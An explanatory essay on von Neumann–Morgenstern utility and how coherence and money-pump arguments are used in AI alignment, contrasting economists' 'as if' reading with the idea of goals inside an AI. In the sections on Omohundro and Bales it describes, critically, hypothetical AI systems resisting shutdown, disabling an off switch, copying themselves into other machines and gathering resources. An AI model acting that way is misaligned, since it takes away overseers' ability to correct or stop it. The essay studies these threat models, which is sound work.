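# Utility functions and coherence arguments in AI alignment, as economists and decision theorists read them

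## Preferences, utility functions and expected utility in economics

Economists use "utility function" to mean a set of numbers that represents an agent's preferences. In writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend, the term often means a goal inside the system that drives its behavior. Both fields cite the same theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, so readers can easily mistake a conclusion about the numbers for a conclusion about the goal.

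### Preferences and ordinal utility

Decision theory begins with an agent's comparisons between options. X ≽ Y means that the agent finds option X at least as preferred as option Y, and all such comparisons together make up the agent's *preference relation*. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) when both hold. An indifferent agent ranks the two options equally. If neither comparison holds, the agent has no ranking of them, a case discussed later under the completeness axiom.

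Theorists disagree about what these comparisons describe. Many economists read them as dispositions to choose, an approach called revealed preference. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), read them as judgments about which option is better, which explain choices but are not themselves choices. On either reading, preferences can have any content. The theory applies equally to a miser and to someone who prefers giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or who prefers his own death to his child's.

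Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and −5, because only their order matters. An *ordinal utility function* is any assignment of numbers that gives the higher number to the preferred option and equal numbers to options that tie. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete (the agent can compare every pair) and transitive (if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z).

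An ordinal utility function ranks options by preference, much as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness. Topaz scores 8 and talc scores 1 because topaz scratches talc, but the scores do not imply that topaz is eight times as hard. The classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick understood utility as an amount of pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically treat it as a measure of preference, so "X has more utility than Y for this agent" means only that the agent prefers X to Y.

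Ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes, are not enough to compare options by expected utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows with an example. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. She most prefers being dry without an umbrella to carry, then being dry with one, then getting wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, carrying the umbrella scores 5 for certain and leaving it at home averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should carry it. If they have utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but carrying the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Expected utility is therefore meaningful only if the numbers represent more than the order of outcomes, and that extra information has to come from the agent's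 preferences.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

It comes from preferences over gambles. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The expression pX + (1−p)Y stands for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise, where X and Y may be final outcomes or lotteries themselves. (The theory also assumes that an agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery that the laws of probability reduce it to.) The *expected utility* of a lottery L is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

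EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Four conditions on the agent's preferences over lotteries, the VNM axioms, do the work.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both) |
| Transitivity | The ranking carries through from one pair to the next. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone. | For 0 < p < 1: X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z |
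| Continuity | If Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is a p from 0 to 1 with pX + (1−p)Z ∼ Y |

The theorem applies to an agent with preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. Those preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so if u works, the functions that work are exactly those of the form au + b, where a is positive and b is any number.

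One direction of the "if and only if" is that an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. They satisfy independence because mixing Z into both lotteries adds the same quantity, (1−p)EU(Z), to each side of the comparison. They satisfy continuity because a weighted average of a high and a low number can take any value in between.

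The continuity axiom implies that every outcome between the best and the worst is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. This reduces every lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that the agent prefers the gamble with the larger chance of the best outcome, and therefore the lottery with the higher expected utility.

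An agent whose preferences violate any one of the axioms therefore has no expected utility representation, meaning that no assignment of utilities to the outcomes will make expected utility match its ranking. The agent may still choose in an orderly way.

Some of the axioms are more plausible than others. Continuity looks doubtful to people who say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. But they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small chance of death. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who devised the theorem, had doubts about completeness. They wrote in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two alternatives he prefers nor say that they are equally desirable. They kept the axiom because the economics of their day already relied on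 it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence as an axiom, and the list of four axioms is a later textbook form. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, they applied probability mixtures to whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of to single lotteries. This assumes that replacing a lottery inside a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good, which is the independence condition. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the condition in 1950. Its absence from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book caused confusion until the economist Edmond Malinvaud explained the omission in 1952.

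Economists and decision theorists class the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a representation theorem, meaning it shows that preferences that obey certain conditions can be described as maximizing some quantity. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is another, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given. Alignment writers often use a different label. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a classical "coherence theorem" and suggests that the outcomes could be whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of events from start to finish. The mathematics permits this because it does not restrict what an outcome may be. A later section discusses how informative a utility function is about an agent when outcomes are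 this detailed.

### Building a utility function

An example with three outcomes shows where utility numbers come from. An agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. We can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, which is only a choice of units. B must have the same expected utility as the lottery, so u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

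These three numbers can now be used to rank lotteries that nobody has asked the agent about. Lottery L gives A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.3. Lottery M gives B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. The table shows their expected utilities, first with the original numbers and then with every utility u replaced by 10u + 5.

| | u | 10u + 5 |
|---|---|---|
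| A | 1 | 15 |
| B | 0.7 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 5 |
| L: 0.5 A, 0.2 B, 0.3 C | 0.5 + 0.14 + 0 = 0.64 | 7.5 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 11.4 |
| M: 0.8 B, 0.2 C | 0.56 + 0 = 0.56 | 9.6 + 1 = 10.6 |

The agent prefers L to M on both scales. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, the new expected utility of any lottery is ten times the old one plus 5, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. A change that only preserves the order of A, B and C can change that ranking. Squaring the utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the outcomes in the right order, but a 60% chance of A (with C otherwise) now has an expected utility of 0.6, higher than B's 0.49. The agent actually requires at least a 70% chance of A before it will give up B.

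The figure 0.64 can also be read as a probability. Replacing B in L with the gamble between A and C that the agent finds equally good turns L into a 64% chance of A and a 36% chance of C. The same replacement turns M into a 56% chance of A. When the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between the two that the agent finds as good as the lottery.

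### What the numbers mean

Since 0.7 and 12 describe B equally well, neither is the amount of utility the agent gets from B. A has about 1.4 times the utility of B on the first scale and 1.25 times on the second. On the scale 10u − 8, A is at 2, B at −1 and C at −8, but the negative number does not make B a bad outcome. Whether an agent has a great deal of utility, or an outcome has none, therefore depends on the choice of scale.

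Ratios of utility differences stay the same under every permitted change of scale. The step from B up to A is 0.3 on the first scale and 3 on the second, and the step from C up to B is 0.7 on the first and 7 on the second, so the ratio is 3 to 7 on both. An observer could check this ratio, because an agent holding B will risk falling to C for a chance of rising to A only if the odds of A against C are at least 7 to 3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave an everyday example. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk is offered either a cup of coffee or a glass that has an equal chance of being filled with tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, his preference for coffee over milk is greater than his preference for tea over coffee.

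Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the measurement of utility with the history of temperature. When people could say only that one body was warmer than another, any scale that gave warmer bodies higher numbers would have served. Gas thermometers narrowed the choice to a zero and a unit, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. Probabilities narrow the choice of utility scale in roughly the way gases did for temperature, but no theory has so far given utility a natural zero or a unit that two agents share.

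Expected utility theory gives agents no shared unit of utility, so it does not support comparisons between them. Two people may have identical preferences over every holiday and every lottery among holidays, while one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Their utility functions are the same. Without further assumptions, the theory gives no basis for saying that Cardiff is worth more to one than to the other, or for adding their utilities together.

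Scholars disagree about whether ratios of utility differences measure how strongly an agent wants things. Some think the theorem provides the measure of strength of preference that economists had long looked for, while others think it defines a new quantity under an old name. Fishburn and Wakker record the disagreement without taking a side. The utility of money illustrates the difference between the two views. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further ducat matters less to a person as he gets richer, so a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper should not. Bernoulli used the value of money to its owner to explain the choice of gamble, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern start from choices among gambles and construct a curve of utility against money that reproduces them.

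Von Neumann and Morgenstern modestly wrote that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They also asked whether a person might enjoy gambling itself, which averaging over outcomes would leave out, and answered that their axioms leave no consistent way to express this enjoyment.

### Describing, advising and summarizing

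Economists use expected utility theory in three ways, and evidence against one use may not count against another. One use is to describe how people actually choose among risks, and experiments can refute that description. The French economist Maurice Allais found the best-known counterexample in the early 1950s. In one version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and people choose between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. But when the prize on tickets 35 to 100 drops to nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble.

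No utility function fits both answers. The first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. The two pairs of options differ only in a prize shared by both options in each pair, and under independence a shared prize should not affect the agent's choice.

Such findings need not refute the theory as advice, because people who depart from it may be making a mistake. Many people do think it is a mistake to violate independence, but many also see nothing irrational in Allais's choices, which is why philosophers speak of a paradox. The theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another but gives almost no guidance on which things are worth wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility as the prevailing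 theory of instrumental rationality, the rationality of means to ends, and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

The "as if" use of utility functions requires the fewest assumptions. An economist who says that a shopper chooses as if she maximized a utility function may mean only that the function reproduces her choices. The shopper need not calculate anything or have the function in her head. Her preferences explain the numbers, so tea has the higher utility because she chooses it, not the reverse.

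The theorem by itself supports only this last use. It guarantees that an agent with orderly preferences *can* be represented as an expected utility maximizer, but there are always other representations. The agent in the example above ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it also ranks them by the square of expected utility on the 0-to-1 scale, which puts L at 0.41 and M at 0.31. Both formulas give the same choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility uses the name "Reality Condition" for the further claim that an agent who can be represented as having certain probabilities and utilities really does have them. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have attacked this claim. Its defenders may reply that having a utility function just is having the corresponding preferences, which makes the claim true by definition, but they must then show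 what the utility function explains that the preferences alone did not.

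## How alignment arguments get from exploitation to a utility maximizer

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes agents that satisfy four axioms, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular agent will satisfy them. Alignment writers argue that an agent that violates the axioms will accept trades that leave it worse off by its own preferences, and that a capable AI system will not make such mistakes. They conclude that a capable system will behave as if it maximizes expected utility, and many go on to predict that it will gather resources and resist shutdown. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known version in 2017.

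### Omohundro's bookie

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI systems that redesign themselves over many generations become more predictable, because self-improvement pushes them toward the economic agent of von Neumann's theory. Economists usually derive that agent from axioms. In an appendix, Omohundro claimed to derive it instead from a lack of vulnerabilities, which he defined as weaknesses that make a system lose resources and get nothing in return.

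The mathematician Warren Smith summarized the proof in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (2008), where he wanted to apply the result to voting. The proof begins by ruling out cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each move around the cycle and end up where it started, so an agent without vulnerabilities has no such cycles.

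The next step of the proof concerns lotteries. Suppose an agent will buy or sell prize A for $10, thinks prize B worthless, and values a coin flip between them at $6. A bookie sells the agent the coin flip for $6, then buys back whichever prize comes up at the agent's own price. He pays $5 on average for the prize, so he gains an average of $1 a round and is almost certain to profit over enough rounds. The agent can avoid this loss only by valuing the coin flip at $5, the average value of the two prizes.

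Both steps of the proof assume more than the avoidance of "ridiculous" exploitation, though Smith was impressed that it needs hardly any axioms beyond that. An agent can avoid cycles by leaving some pairs of options unranked, and then no assignment of numbers represents its preferences. The bookie step depends on money, as Smith acknowledged, and on how much each dollar matters to the agent. A householder who insures against fire pays the insurer more, on average, than he gets back, but he may still be maximizing expected utility, because one ruinous loss would hurt him more than many small premiums do. The bookie's profit is evidence of inconsistency only when the sums are small enough that every dollar matters about equally.

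In a sequel, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. He predicted that, without special precautions, it would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He attributed these behaviors to the nature of a system that pursues a goal, not to anything its programmers had put in.

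### Yudkowsky's consistent prices

Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He imagines a reader who asks why an AI would care about a formalism that happens to be popular with academics. He answers that an agent whose choices do not fit the formalism wastes things it wants. He begins with a person whose preferences among pizza toppings run in a circle and then turns to a hospital.

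Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million to spend and cares only about the number of lives he saves. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100. Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine. He could cancel the transplant, buy the machine, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over, so his original plan was a dominated strategy. If no such swap would save more lives, everything he bought costs no more per life than anything he refused. An observer can pick a price per life between the two groups and describe Robert as willing to pay up to that much to save a life.

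This reasoning is exact only when each option's cost is small compared with the budget. Robert cannot buy an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, although it costs only $2,000 per life. If he has $4 million left, he may have to pass over an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million and take one that saves 8 lives for $4 million.

Robert may not value all lives equally. Suppose he gives up saving eight old people to save two children, and elsewhere gives up saving one child to save two old people. If he makes the first choice once and the second twice, he saves four fewer old people and no more children. Yudkowsky makes the same argument with fruit instead of lives because it is less distracting.

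| Alice's trades | Apples | Oranges | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 | |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | an orange worth at least 4 apples |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | an orange worth at most 2 apples |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | an orange worth at most 3 apples |

No single exchange rate between apples and oranges fits all three trades, and Alice has lost three apples for nothing. If she wants apples, she would have done better to refuse every trade, whatever she thinks of oranges.

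The example follows from a general result about linear inequalities. Either one set of positive prices is consistent with every trade Alice accepted or refused, or she could end up with more of one fruit and no less of any other by undoing some accepted trades and taking some refused ones. This may require fractions of trades, which is why indivisible options caused trouble in Robert's case. If such prices exist, any fruit can serve as the unit. Yudkowsky gives an apple a value of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5, and calls this scale a utility function.

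He gets probabilities in a similar way. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. This person would trade one apple for a bet that pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04, and would lose a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. If the two chances added up to only 90%, the person would refuse to trade one apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. An agent that avoids both mistakes must assign chances that add up to 100%.

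Yudkowsky qualifies these conclusions. He has shown only that Robert's outward behavior fits a price, and Robert may never have thought of one. If Robert accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his behavior equally well. The argument does not establish what anyone should value, and it leaves out feelings about risk itself. Yudkowsky concedes that a person who enjoys being certain of a prize has a preference that does not fit the formalism.

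His larger concession is that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, so even a powerful AI will fall short of it. He replies that if the machine is incoherent only in ways humans cannot notice, it will still look coherent to them. But the prediction then depends on who is observing, and another AI system might notice what humans miss.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky says that nothing in the essay is really a coherence theorem, and he calls his examples intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist. He points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, but says he does not know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. The examples also begin with agents that already want something. Robert wants to save lives and Alice wants fruit. The argument shows that they should trade off the things they want at consistent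 rates, but it does not show that an AI system will want anything.

### The argument in numbered steps

Critics have since restated the argument to examine each premise separately. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, credits the argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky but notes that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced. The version below separates the claim that advanced AI systems will be coherent (steps 1 to 3) from the claim that they will be dangerous (steps 4 to 6).

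| Step | Claim | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent that is not representable as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. | The theorems that writers cite do not imply this, and money pumps need further assumptions, above all for completeness. |
| 2 | Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. | Full protection against exploitation may cost a system more than it gains. |
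| 3 | So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as maximizing expected utility. | Follows from 1 and 2. |
| 4 | A system representable in this way will be goal-directed, acting to bring about certain results across many circumstances. | If outcomes are whole trajectories, some utility function fits any behavior. |
| 5 | For most goals, a system does better if it keeps running and controls more resources. | Designers may be able to give a system preferences that provide no reason to resist shutdown. |
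| 6 | So sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to resist shutdown and acquire resources. | Follows from 3, 4 and 5. |

Step 1 is a coherence theorem in the narrow sense, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not enough on its own, because it links axioms to a utility function and has nothing to do with losses. Defenders therefore need a separate argument that violating each axiom leads to a loss. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives such an argument for every axiom. But he defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, and proving that an agent would be irrational does not show that nobody will build it.

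Bales thinks step 1 fails most plainly for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than take any gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Assume also that a slightly worse version of A, such as A minus a penny, is still better than B. The agent will then pay a penny to remove any risk of C, whether 10% or one in a billion. It gets something for its penny every time, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish. Bales calls such an agent "quasi-exploitable" and doubts that advanced AI systems would have to avoid being so. A system that treats infinite suffering as infinitely bad, for example, would be quasi-exploitable.

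The objection is correct but weakens the alignment argument only a little. As Bales points out, theorists have formal models of agents that violate continuity, and a modeler can also keep the axiom as a simplification. Completeness matters more, because an agent that cannot rank some options behaves differently in ways that designers might want.

Omohundro and Bales support step 2 differently. Omohundro argued that a system that can rewrite its own code will remove its vulnerabilities. Bales is unsure that systems will modify themselves in this way, so he considers a broader argument based on how AI is developed. Developers try to make systems competent, keep the most capable ones and abandon the rest, and increasingly use AI in the process. If exploitability interferes with competence, these practices should reduce exploitability. Bales accepts that there will be some pressure in this direction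 but doubts that it will remove exploitability altogether. He suggests the weaker claim that AI systems will come to resemble expected utility maximizers more closely than they otherwise would. Whether selection works this way is partly an empirical question, which a later section covers.

**Step 3.** The argument concludes that a system will act as if it maximized expected utility. Bales considers only this claim about behavior, because it is enough for prediction.

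The chess robot shows what steps 4 to 6 add. Suppose a game of good chess has a utility of 1 and no chess has a utility of 0. The robot has a 90% chance of playing if it leaves its off switch alone and a 99% chance if it disables the switch, so disabling the switch has the higher expected utility, 0.99 against 0.9. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a machine that wants to play chess, and cannot play once it is off, should try to stay on.

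The reasoning is simple because it starts from a goal that shutdown would frustrate. Consider a second robot that assigns a utility of 1 to being off by midnight and 0 to everything else. It satisfies all four axioms, nobody can money-pump it, and it will help whoever reaches for the switch. Step 3 applies to both robots, so it cannot explain why the chess robot resists. Whether a robot resists depends on which outcomes it cares about, and steps 4 and 5 are claims about which outcomes AI systems are likely to care about. Bales similarly argues that knowing a system behaves as if it maximized expected utility is of little use without a way to predict its actions, and that it may sometimes matter more to ask what goals, if any, the system will develop.

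### The argument in 2026

Writers still use the early steps to introduce newcomers to the subject. In his September 2026 survey for mathematicians, Levine states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and asks why anyone should expect real agents to fit it. He answers that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle, so competition may over time favor agents that are well modeled as maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them that way.

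This is a cautious version of step 2, and it covers less than the theorem requires. Levine's example of an exploitable agent violates transitivity, and he gives no example for the other three axioms.

Levine adds a point that Omohundro could not have made in the same form, which is that developers now train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning. This method scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into the training process. That objective does not by itself replace the argument from exploitation because, as Levine warns in a footnote, an agent trained on a reward often does not adopt it as its own goal, especially in circumstances unlike its training. The reward therefore need not match the utility function, if there is one, that represents the agent's preferences.

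Levine also considers it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power. The ideal agent must update its beliefs exactly and then find the best plan among exponentially many trajectories. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty in 2017 and answered it by appealing to what humans can notice. Levine instead presents a second model, from neuroscience, in which an agent with limited computing power acts to make its own predictions come true.

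## Three different things called a utility function

Alignment writers use "utility function" for numbers that summarize a system's choices, for a goal inside the system that causes those choices, and for an objective that its designers wrote down. One machine can have all three, and they may differ. Using one phrase for all of them obscures the gap between Omohundro's chess robot, which resists shutdown because it wants to play chess, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which do not settle whether a machine wants anything.

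### One chess program, three functions

Suppose designers train a program by having it play millions of games against copies of itself. They score each game 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the training process adjusts the program to raise its average score. These scores are the designers' objective.

An observer who knows nothing about the training then watches the finished program play against people. In some positions it can either force a draw or launch an attack that ends in a win or a loss. It attacks when such attacks win more than 65% of the time, and otherwise it takes the draw. If a win has utility 1 and a loss 0, a draw must have utility 0.65 for these numbers to summarize the program's choices.

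The designers' scores put a draw halfway between a loss and a win, so a program that maximized its average score would attack whenever it had a better than even chance. This program is more cautious. It may value a draw as the designers do but misjudge its chances, having learned to expect strong defense from its copies, which defend better than people do. An attack that beats a copy half the time beats a person 65% of the time. Or it may judge its chances correctly and favor draws more than the designers intended, and the observer would see the same moves in either case.

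Neither set of numbers has to exist inside the program. Suppose the program looks several moves ahead, scores each position it could reach and plays toward the highest score. Those scores cause its moves, because changing them would change its play. Now imagine a second program that is only a table, copied from the first, that lists a move for every possible position. (Nobody could build it, because chess has too many positions.) The second program makes the same moves, so the observer would assign it the same utilities, but it contains no scores.

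| Meaning of "utility function" | In the chess example | What would show the claim to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that summarize choices | Win 1, draw 0.65, loss 0, for both programs | Choices that violate one of the axioms |
| A goal inside the system that causes its choices | The position scores in the searching program; nothing comparable in the table | Evidence that changing the scores leaves the moves unchanged |
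| An objective that designers wrote | Win 1, draw 0, loss −1 | Evidence that the designers used different scores |

### Why economists stop at the summary

Economists once used utility to explain preferences. Before the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they largely agreed that people make decisions in pursuit of pleasure, so a person preferred X to Y because X yielded more of it. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Later economists reversed the order of explanation. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz in *Three kinds of preference*, they usually take preference as the more basic concept and treat the principle that rational agents prefer whatever has higher expected utility as an implicit definition of utility.

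If preferences define utility, then utility cannot also explain preferences. The observer gave a draw a utility of 0.65 to match the chess program's preference for a guaranteed draw over a 60% chance of winning, so the program doesn't have that preference because 0.65 is greater than 0.60. Saying that it does is like saying that topaz scratches talc because topaz has a higher number on the Mohs scale. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the game theorist Howard Raiffa put this mistake first in a list of common misreadings in *Games and Decisions* (1957). The game theorist Ken Binmore calls it the "causal utility fallacy" in *Rational Decisions* (2008).

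The other misreadings Luce and Raiffa describe also treat the numbers as quantities of something inside the agent. One of them counts an agent's caution about risk twice. A program gives a draw a utility of 0.65 instead of 0.5 because it is cautious, so a certain draw has the same expected utility as an attack with a 65% chance of winning. Someone who argues that the program should take the draw because the attack's utility varies more counts that caution again.

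Another misreading, according to Luce and Raiffa, is to treat differences in utility as strengths of preference. The program's utility rises by 0.65 from a loss to a draw and by 0.35 from a draw to a win. They argue that this doesn't show the program cares more about avoiding defeat than about winning, because it has only chosen between gambles and has never compared one improvement with another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were less cautious, and their example of tea, coffee and milk used gambles to compare the sizes of two preferences. Luce and Raiffa's list of misreadings also includes comparisons of utility between agents, like the one between the two holidaymakers earlier.

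Economists lose little by treating a utility function as only a summary of an agent's choices. As long as the agent keeps satisfying the axioms, economists can use the function to predict its choices among new gambles, as with lotteries L and M. They can also apply this method to a company or an animal without looking for a utility function inside it.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version of this view in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that economists should test theories only against choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. By that standard, the searching program and the table do not differ in any way that matters to economics.

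### The case for real preferences

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject matter. Archaeologists study pots to learn how people lived, and physicists infer electrons from trails in a cloud chamber. Economists could likewise use only choices as evidence and still regard preferences as real states that cause those choices. Mentalism is the view that preferences are such states, and behaviorism is the view that they only redescribe behavior.

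Their main argument starts from the scientific practice of accepting that something exists if the best theory of a subject cannot be true without it. The best theories of decision making refer to preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept that these are real unless there is a special reason to doubt the theories.

A behaviorist could answer that the theories contain only mathematical objects, such as a ranking or a function, and that nothing mental follows. Dietrich and List respond with functionalism, the view that a mental state's role determines what kind of state it is. A preference is whatever directs an agent's actions, and a belief is whatever represents the world to it. Neither has to match an identifiable pattern in the brain. For example, the simplest way to predict that a cat will come into the kitchen at dinnertime is to suppose that it wants food and believes there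 is some there, since tracing its nerve signals would be hopeless.

Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show that the dispute affects practice. A dinner guest who likes large apples takes the medium one from a bowl of three, out of politeness. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because he picks the medium apple over the small one the first time and the small one over the medium the second. The guest may have preferences about apples in particular social settings, or he may follow a rule against taking the largest. We cannot tell which from his choices alone, so Dietrich and List recommend looking for other evidence, such as what he says about his reasons.

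The chess program poses the same kind of problem, since misjudging its chances of winning and preferring draws produce the same moves. The extra evidence may be easier to get here. If the program calculates its chance of winning before each attack, an engineer can compare those estimates with the results of the games.

This defense of real preferences supports the alignment argument less than it might seem to. Dietrich and List explicitly deny that a theory of choice must describe an agent as maximizing a single function. Some agents may follow a set of constraints or stop at the first option that is good enough, and only research can show which agents do. Their argument also depends on decision theory being the best available theory of the agent, which is much better established for shoppers than for neural networks. And if a preference is whatever directs an agent's actions, even the look-up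 table might count as one, so the definition needs more detail before it can distinguish the two chess programs.

Some philosophers think preferences are real but don't treat utility as something further behind them. Lara Buchak has described a stronger view, on which an agent's utility function corresponds to a "real mental state" that preferences only help an observer discover. Wedgwood doesn't think of utility this way and takes it to measure how strongly the agent prefers some prospects to others. Thoma (2021) sides with the economists in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, arguing that even people who want decision theory to give everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires should interpret its preferences behaviorally.

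Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing how agents behave, but that theorists who want to say how agents *should* behave need the behaviorist one. The alignment argument starts from the standard that agents should not accept losses by their own preferences, and ends with a prediction about what machines will do and why. If Okasha is right, the meaning of "utility function" has to change partway through the argument.

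### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar point in a reply to Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts. Grace was defending the claim that coherence arguments give AI systems some push toward goal-directed behavior. Her critics had pointed out that any behavior fits some utility function if outcomes are whole trajectories, as a later section explains. Grace answered that behavior isn't coherent just because an observer can find such a function. She argued that coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

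Ngo distinguished two conceptions of expected utility maximization. The *behavioral* one defines the utility function purely in terms of what the agent does. It applies to every agent, so it cannot separate those with worrying goals from the rest. A more useful conception would refer to something inside the agent and explain what makes it goal-directed, but Ngo thought nobody had yet supplied one. Grace had suggested that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but this too describes behavior.

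Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points within a game, and real people do die from too much damage, but it does not follow that people have health points. Another participant replied that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because theorems showing that doctors would best decide whom to treat first by assigning each patient health points would be a great advance, even if nobody had defined "damage" precisely. Ngo agreed that such numbers could help doctors set priorities, and he thought economists use utilities in much the same way. But he expected the numbers to mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, and he thought AI designers were in a similar position.

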